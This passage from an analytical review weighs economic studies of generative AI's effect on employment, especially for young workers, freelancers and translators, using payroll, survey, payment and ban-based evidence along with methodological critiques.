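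Four years is the upper limit for this delay, because the many people who join at 23 or 24 speed up the adjustment. The explanation also requires hiring in exposed work to have stayed low after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024. If the gap widened much further in 2027, it would be hard to attribute that to a hiring slump that began in spring 2022. The growth of the gap up to June 2026 already makes a purely temporary shock less likely, but it doesn't rule out a lasting change in hiring for reasons other than AI.

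### Technology firms, remote work and education

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues regressed the change in each occupation's employment of young workers since November 2022 on the occupation's exposure quintile, and added one control at a time. These estimates use data from companies with records since 2018.

| Control | Most exposed quintile relative to least exposed, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
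|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

In the larger set of companies with records since 2021, the gap is 19.3 points. Excluding computer occupations reduces it to 19.0, and excluding technology firms reduces it to 16.6. Neither a slump confined to the technology industry nor the 2022 tax change on software research can therefore explain most of the gap.

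Studies disagree on whether remote work, rather than AI, explains the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for working from home. A plausible reason is that beginners are harder to train remotely. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on ADP data, including both AI exposure and remote work, the fall in the junior share of new hires was associated with AI exposure, not remote work.

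Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and define juniors by role, while the ADP version uses payroll data and defines them by age. Until someone explains which difference matters, remote work remains a serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the falling junior share. In the ADP version, the decline also began before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. An additional standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.52 percentage points in the junior share between 2019 and 2025, but 0.64 points of that had already appeared in 2022.

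Education is the most important control. Including it halves the estimate in the table, and in the set of companies since 2021 it reduces the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, with a standard error of 7.5. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, education is a confounder and the smaller estimates are better. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. If the share of graduates mostly indicates how easily AI can do the work, controlling for it removes part of AI's effect.

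It is hard to separate the effect of AI exposure from a general slump in graduate work in these data, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates. Comparing occupations with similar levels of education helps a little. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young employment fell overall and exposure made less difference, which looks like a graduate slump. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, young employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed, which a graduate slump can't explain. Exposed jobs that rarely allow remote work include bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, though older kinds of software could also have reduced demand for some of them.

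### The gap before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs deteriorated early, and the payroll data show a similar pattern. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. By November 2022 it had lost that gain, and it has since fallen about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if this were only the end of a pandemic boom, the decline should have stopped at the old level instead of continuing for more than three years.

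The argument is persuasive against the claim that the end of the boom was the only cause, but less persuasive against the claim that the decline continued a longer trend. The relative position of exposed jobs fell by about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022, and by about 0.40 points a month from then until June 2026. The decline therefore did not accelerate after ChatGPT, and extending the earlier slope would predict all of the later fall. A straight line is a crude prediction, since there were good reasons for the first fall to end in 2022. But attributing the later decline to AI requires assuming that one cause stopped at about the time another began, and that both happened to reduce employment at nearly the same rate.

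### Occupations where AI does the task itself

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' best evidence that AI played a role comes from Anthropic's data on Claude, which distinguish conversations where a person hands over a task (automation) from those where the person and Claude work on it together (collaboration). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 9.8 points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation, with a standard error of 1.8. The estimated difference was 3.6 points for ages 26 to 30 and less than one point for workers over 40. Collaboration had no clear association with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

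The result holds with newer Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026. Explanations based on interest rates don't predict it, and Iscenko and Curto Millet's essay, written before this regression appeared, doesn't address it specifically. The result isn't decisive, because the tasks people hand over are standardised and easy to check, and employers can also send such tasks abroad or automate them with ordinary software. The regression includes the three measures of Claude use but neither education nor sensitivity to interest rates, so it doesn't show whether the association would remain after adding the control that weakened the main result.

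Geographic differences offer similar support for an effect of AI, with a similar weakness. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. By region, it fell 21% in the West and 7% in the South. If the technology companies that over-hired during the pandemic are mostly in the places where AI use is highest, a correction in their hiring would produce the same pattern.

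### A smaller gap in national surveys

The ADP clients in the study are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. The table shows employment growth among young workers in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed quintile.

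| | ADP | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23 | −21 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The national gap is so small that it could be zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional services, information and finance, so the ADP result for those industries probably isn't peculiar to ADP's clients. But these industries account for 34% of young workers in the ADP data and only about 22% nationally. In schools, hospitals and government offices, young people in exposed occupations did much better than those in less exposed ones.

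Young people who would have joined a bank or a software company may have found office work in the public sector or in health care instead. In that case AI, or whatever else caused the decline, moved many of them to other employers without leaving them unemployed. Alternatively, the survey may be misleading, because the Census Bureau revised its estimates of immigration for 2024, which changed how much weight each respondent gets. Counting every respondent equally widens the national gap from 2 points to 5, still far less than in the ADP data. The 19% is therefore not a reliable estimate for all young Americans in exposed occupations.

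### Canada, France and the Yale Budget Lab

Evidence from Canada gives less support to an effect of AI. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that weren't. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Mehdi and Frenette can't say whether recent trends reflect AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or the trade dispute with the United States.

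A newer Statistics Canada study looked at hiring itself and found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). The Bank of Canada, however, found a growing risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations. As in the ADP data, the risk grew because unemployed people found work less often, not because more workers lost their jobs. But the bank measures the increase from 2019, so it can't attribute all of it to generative AI.

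French data look more like the American ones. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported for the Banque de France in October 2026 that companies had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at companies that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at others. As with the British adverts, the American tax rule can't be the cause, but interest rates could be, because the European Central Bank also began raising them in 2022. Young people's employment has also declined in Denmark, but researchers there didn't find that AI was the cause.

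The Budget Lab at Yale University studies whether the American labour market as a whole is changing unusually fast. Its first report, from October 2025, found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that this began before AI became widespread. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) lists among its key points that measures of exposure to AI showed no relationship with employment or unemployment. Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (2026) reports that the June 2026 update again found no major unemployment from AI and compared AI's impact with the early years of the internet. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* adds that people in highly exposed occupations weren't staying unemployed for longer.

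Yale's results are compatible with the gap among young workers. Fewer than 10% of the employees in the ADP data are aged 22 to 25, and 57% of those worked in the two most exposed quintiles in 2022. If employment in that last group had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would be at most about 1.2% higher (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). A change of that size, spread over dozens of occupations and nearly four years, would be very hard to see in the national mix of jobs.

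## Comparing AI users with non-users, and other sources of evidence

The ADP study gives every accountant the same exposure score, whether or not they use AI. Researchers who know which people or companies use AI can instead compare users with non-users in the same occupation, so a slump that hits all accountants equally cancels out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't do this because ADP's records don't identify the employers. The comparison also assumes parallel trends, in this case that the incomes of users and non-users would have changed equally without AI. That assumption is hard to defend because people and companies choose whether to use AI.

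### Danish workers and their employers

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, marketers, software developers and office clerks. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and 115,000 in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. Statistics Denmark matched the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. The paper is a revision of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) with no new survey round, so its results concern the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

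People who went on to use chatbots already earned more before ChatGPT than similar people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged them and 4% for other users, and it didn't change after ChatGPT came out. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in either direction. The 2025 version of their paper had put that limit at 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). They also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or saved more than an hour a day.

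Users' earnings had been growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so the regression behind the 2% figure includes a separate linear trend for users. That trend also absorbs part of any effect that builds up slowly. With two years of data on each side of the release, an effect that grew steadily to 4% would average 3% in the second year, but the regression would estimate only about 2%. The month-by-month estimates don't include this trend, and they rule out changes larger than 3%.

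The 2024 sample is also subject to survivorship bias, because it includes only people who still worked in one of the 11 occupations that June. A marketer who lost her job to a chatbot in 2023 and became a nurse would be missing. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also followed everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including people who later left. Hours changed no differently for people from workplaces that encouraged chatbots than for people from other workplaces.

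Humlum and Vestergaard also tested whether employers' use of chatbots explains the decline in young Danes' employment. Young workers' share of employment, initially about 8%, fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The estimates suggest that chatbots lowered this share by at most a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged their use. Since 43% of workplaces did so, Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of the overall fall, or less than a quarter. This is good evidence that employers' early adoption of chatbots did not cause most of the decline.

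The calculation assumes that chatbots had no effect at the other workplaces, but many people there used them too. Where employers offered no encouragement, software or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% did so daily. Encouragement alone raised these figures to 76% and 18%, a difference of 11 daily users per 100 workers. If each daily user allowed an employer to do without a tenth of a full-time job, total hours at encouraging workplaces would fall by only 1.1% relative to the others. The study couldn't detect a fall that small, because its estimate for total hours only rules out effects larger than 2%.

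Users changed occupation more often than non-users. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This difference doesn't measure AI's effect, because people often change occupation to earn more, and some may have started using a chatbot because they were new to the work.

### American companies that pay for AI

Payment records show when a company started buying AI and how much it spent. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links records from Ramp, which handles business payments, to employment histories from online profiles for 21,559 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter once the firm has paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months in a row.

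Before adopting AI, adopters had median staff growth of 6.0% a year and 34% had venture capital, compared with 1.6% and 9.5% for firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compare each adopter with firms that adopted later, using only the months before those firms did. Over two years, the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee grew by 10.2% relative to later adopters, and their entry-level staff grew by 12.0%. The other two thirds showed no clear change.

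The size of the effect is a reason to doubt that AI caused it. By the 24th month, the estimated increase in employment at heavy spenders reaches 57%, though the estimate is imprecise. These firms had 27 employees on average, so that would mean 15 more, yet they at first spent only about $34 per employee on AI each month, or roughly $900 a month per firm. It seems more likely that many of them had just raised money. A start-up that receives an investment in March might begin paying for AI in April and hire people for the rest of the year. Until March, it would look just like a start-up that raises money and adopts AI a year later, so comparing earlier trends wouldn't reveal the difference. The main regression controls for industry but not for investment.

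Failed start-ups may also be missing from the later months, because a firm stays in the analysis only while it has at least five employees and spends at least $5,000 a month through Ramp. If adopters that ran out of money dropped out, the remaining ones would make AI's effect on employment look better than it was. The study shows that many heavy buyers of AI were expanding, including at entry level, but it doesn't show that AI caused the expansion.

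Two other 2026 studies use differences in adoption across the labour market and reach different conclusions. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that, across detailed industries, occupations that mostly involve carrying out tasks did not shrink more in industries that had used AI before 2022. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that the rates at which workers found or switched jobs fell more for those with both high AI exposure and high AI adoption than for others. The results may differ because heavy users of AI also tend to be heavy users of other digital technology. *Execution and Evaluation* concludes that data on broad sectors can't separate AI use from use of other digital technology, so a slump in digital industries could look like an effect of AI adoption.

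### Freelancers whose clients use AI

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026) raises four objections to studies that compare AI adopters with non-adopters. The first is that adoption is endogenous, meaning it depends on things that also affect employment, such as a start-up's new investment. The other three are poor measurement, anticipation and market-wide effects.

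Measures of AI use are poor because surveys and payment records capture different kinds of use. Kharazian and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau found 17% to 20% of companies used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives put the figure at about 78% in November 2025. Payment records miss employees who use free chatbots. If half of the supposed non-adopters use AI and respond to it like adopters, comparing the two groups will show only half of AI's effect.

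Anticipation can reverse the result. Suppose a bank stops hiring juniors in January 2024 because it expects AI to do their work, but doesn't buy the software until January 2025. Its hiring doesn't change when it adopts AI, so the study finds no effect. During 2024, the bank is also in the comparison group of later adopters, so its hiring freeze makes companies that adopted AI earlier look as if they were growing because of it.

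Market-wide effects matter most for freelancers, because a client's use of AI can cost a freelancer her income whether or not she uses AI herself. The table uses invented figures to show how a copywriter's monthly income changes in each case.

| | Her clients don't use AI | Her clients use AI |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't use AI | $0 | −$300 |
| She uses AI | +$50 | −$250 |

If a quarter of copywriters are in each cell, they lose $125 a month on average. But users do $50 better than non-users in both columns, so a study that compares the two groups finds that AI raises income by $50. The comparison measures what a copywriter gains by using AI when her clients' use of it is held fixed, so it leaves out the income she loses because they use it.

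Humlum and Vestergaard call this problem the "missing intercept" and argue that it is small in their data. In their model, adopters affect other people's pay and employment only if their own pay or employment changes, and they found no such change. Of the workers who didn't use chatbots, 99.5% said AI had not affected their earnings. Both arguments are fairly convincing for employees. But a magazine can keep the same staff on the same hours and pay while it stops buying articles from freelancers. The Danish earnings records cover employees, so they would not show the freelancers' lost income. The 11 occupations also do not include translators or illustrators.

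### Italy's month without ChatGPT

A ban avoids self-selection because it removes access both for people who would have chosen to use AI and for people who wouldn't. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports that Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 and that the ban lasted one month. Researchers can compare Italians with other Europeans during that month. They have to assume that the ban really stopped people from using ChatGPT and that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is easier to believe for a month than for three years.

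Italy's ban on ChatGPT didn't stop programmers from using it for long. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered, and internet data suggest that people had found ways around it. A later study of 36,000 users, *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, found that less experienced Italians produced more and better code during the ban. So it isn't clear that losing ChatGPT made the typical programmer less productive.

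Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to the technology underperformed those in less exposed companies by around 9% during the ban. A month's lost output can't explain a gap that large, because a company worth ten years of profits would lose less than 1% of its value if it lost a whole month's profits. Investors may have feared a lasting ban or stricter regulation in general, or something else may have hurt the same companies.

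A ban can reduce a worker's output within hours, but her income depends on prices and relationships that change much more slowly. An Italian company that had replaced its copywriter with ChatGPT in February would probably not look for another copywriter in April, especially if it expected the ban to end soon. A salaried programmer receives the same pay in a month when she writes less code. Service outages are even less suited to measuring lost income because they usually last only hours.

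A month also contains too little freelance work to reveal the ban's effect. In Hui and colleagues' data, 18% of freelancers started a job in an average month. At that rate, about 180 out of 1,000 Italian copywriters would find work in a normal month, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 12. If ChatGPT had taken 7% of the work and the ban restored all of it, only about 13 more copywriters would find a job, an increase that a researcher couldn't tell from ordinary variation.

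Countries where ChatGPT remains unavailable for years would give researchers a long enough period to study, but on an international platform the freelancer and the client often live in different countries. A translator in a country without access can lose American clients to ChatGPT without being able to use it herself. Comparing her with a translator who has access would show how useful ChatGPT is to translators, not how many clients both lost to it. To measure that lost demand, a researcher would need to study clients without access, such as local companies buying work in the local language. The stock-image marketplace's rule on AI images and the leaked anime model are closer to such a test, because they changed what buyers could get, and did so for much longer than a month.

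### Translators before ChatGPT

Translators were losing work to software long before 2022. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) studied 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation service as a mobile app. They found that the number of translators had declined where people used Google Translate more. Better machine translation also reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs.

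Places that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways, and causation could run in the opposite direction. For example, if a city's only translation agency closes, its customers may turn to Google Translate. Frey and Llanos-Paredes therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use Google Translate but doesn't otherwise affect translators' jobs. This analysis supported the same conclusion. Immigration would be a poor instrument because new arrivals may use Google Translate and also increase the need for interpreters.

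Convoco, which describes similar research on nearly 700 American cities, contrasts the loss of translators' jobs with the growth of the US translation industry from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. The industry grew by about 10%, but consumer prices rose by about 18%. Unless the figures are already adjusted for inflation, the industry shrank by about 6% in real terms, so weak demand might also explain some of the lost jobs.

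Qiao, Rui and Xiong found that translators' work and earnings fell relative to construction designers' after 2022, but this history changes what would probably have happened to translators without generative AI. As with British authors' incomes, the estimated effect of AI depends on the earlier trend. If translators' jobs had been declining by 3% a year and then declined by 7% a year for three years, the total decline would be 20%, but generative AI would be responsible for a loss of only 12%.

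Even the 12% depends on how machine translation would have developed without ChatGPT. If Google's system would have improved faster after 2022 anyway, the loss due to generative AI is smaller. If Google Translate had already taken most of the easy work, the earlier decline might have slowed without ChatGPT, and the loss due to generative AI is larger. The decline before 2022 is a confounder in a study of generative AI, but it is part of the effect in a study of AI in general.

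### Following clients' money to freelancers' incomes

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp's payment records to compare companies' spending on Upwork, Fiverr and similar freelance marketplaces with their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Between the last quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of companies' total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that had used a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on any marketplace three years later.

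Stevens then grouped companies by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, that share had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the group that had relied on marketplaces most than in the group that had relied on them least, and the share going to AI had risen by 0.8 points more. These differences work out to about 5 cents of extra AI spending for every dollar no longer spent on freelancers. Stevens's own estimate is 3 cents for the most reliant group and 30 cents for the group just below it.

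Stevens interprets the low ratio as a large cost saving, but it could also mean that AI replaced only a small part of the work. If a company cuts its freelance spending by $100, and AI costing $3 replaces $10 of that work, the ratio is 3 cents per dollar cut. The company saved $7 by using AI, and it cut the other $90 for other reasons.

There is good reason to expect spending to fall even without AI. Many companies hire freelancers for a project and stop when it ends, so companies that spent heavily in one quarter would usually spend less later. Matching writers on a single good month creates the same kind of false decline. Stevens acknowledges that the companies most reliant on freelancers had spent a significantly higher share on marketplaces in late 2021, so their decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The regression's AI period also includes the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came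 out.

Researchers could estimate how much of the fall is normal by repeating the analysis with companies that used freelancers in an earlier year and following them for three years, all before ChatGPT's release. Ramp's records would still not show what happened to the freelancers, since a company that leaves Upwork may hire the same copywriter directly.

*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, links surveys of American companies' AI use to W-2 forms, on which employers report each employee's wages. The forms provide actual earnings rather than salaries estimated from online profiles. But companies don't file W-2s for independent freelancers, so the linked data also leave out the workers companies can most easily drop.

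The best data would connect three things: which clients use AI and when they started, what each of them pays each freelancer, and each freelancer's total income from all sources, including salaried work. Tax records could supply much of the last two, because businesses in many countries report payments to contractors. Payment records or surveys could supply the first. A researcher could then measure each freelancer's exposure through her own clients:

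Exposure_i = Σ_c s_ic × A_c

Here s_ic is the share of freelancer i's 2022 income that came from client c, and A_c equals 1 if that client later adopted AI. The shares are fixed at 2022 because AI may have changed which clients a freelancer worked for later.

Suppose one group of translators earned 80% of its 2022 income from clients that later adopted AI, and another group earned 20% from such clients. The first group's total income then falls by 20%, and the second's by 8%. Dividing the 12-point difference in losses by the 60-point difference in the share of income from these clients implies that income would fall by 20 percentage points more for a translator whose clients all adopted AI than for one whose clients did not. An equal decline in demand for all translation would cancel out because it would affect both groups. Because the data include all income, a translator who replaced a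 lost client with a teaching job would be counted as losing only the difference in income between the two.

The clients that adopted AI might also have been cutting their budgets for other reasons. The researcher could check this by comparing what the same client spends on translation and on work that AI can't do, such as event photography. If both fell equally, AI would be an unlikely explanation. The estimates imply that a translator with no AI-using clients would lose 4% of her income. That loss could come from a weak economy, or from translators who had lost their own clients to AI and were now competing for her clients.
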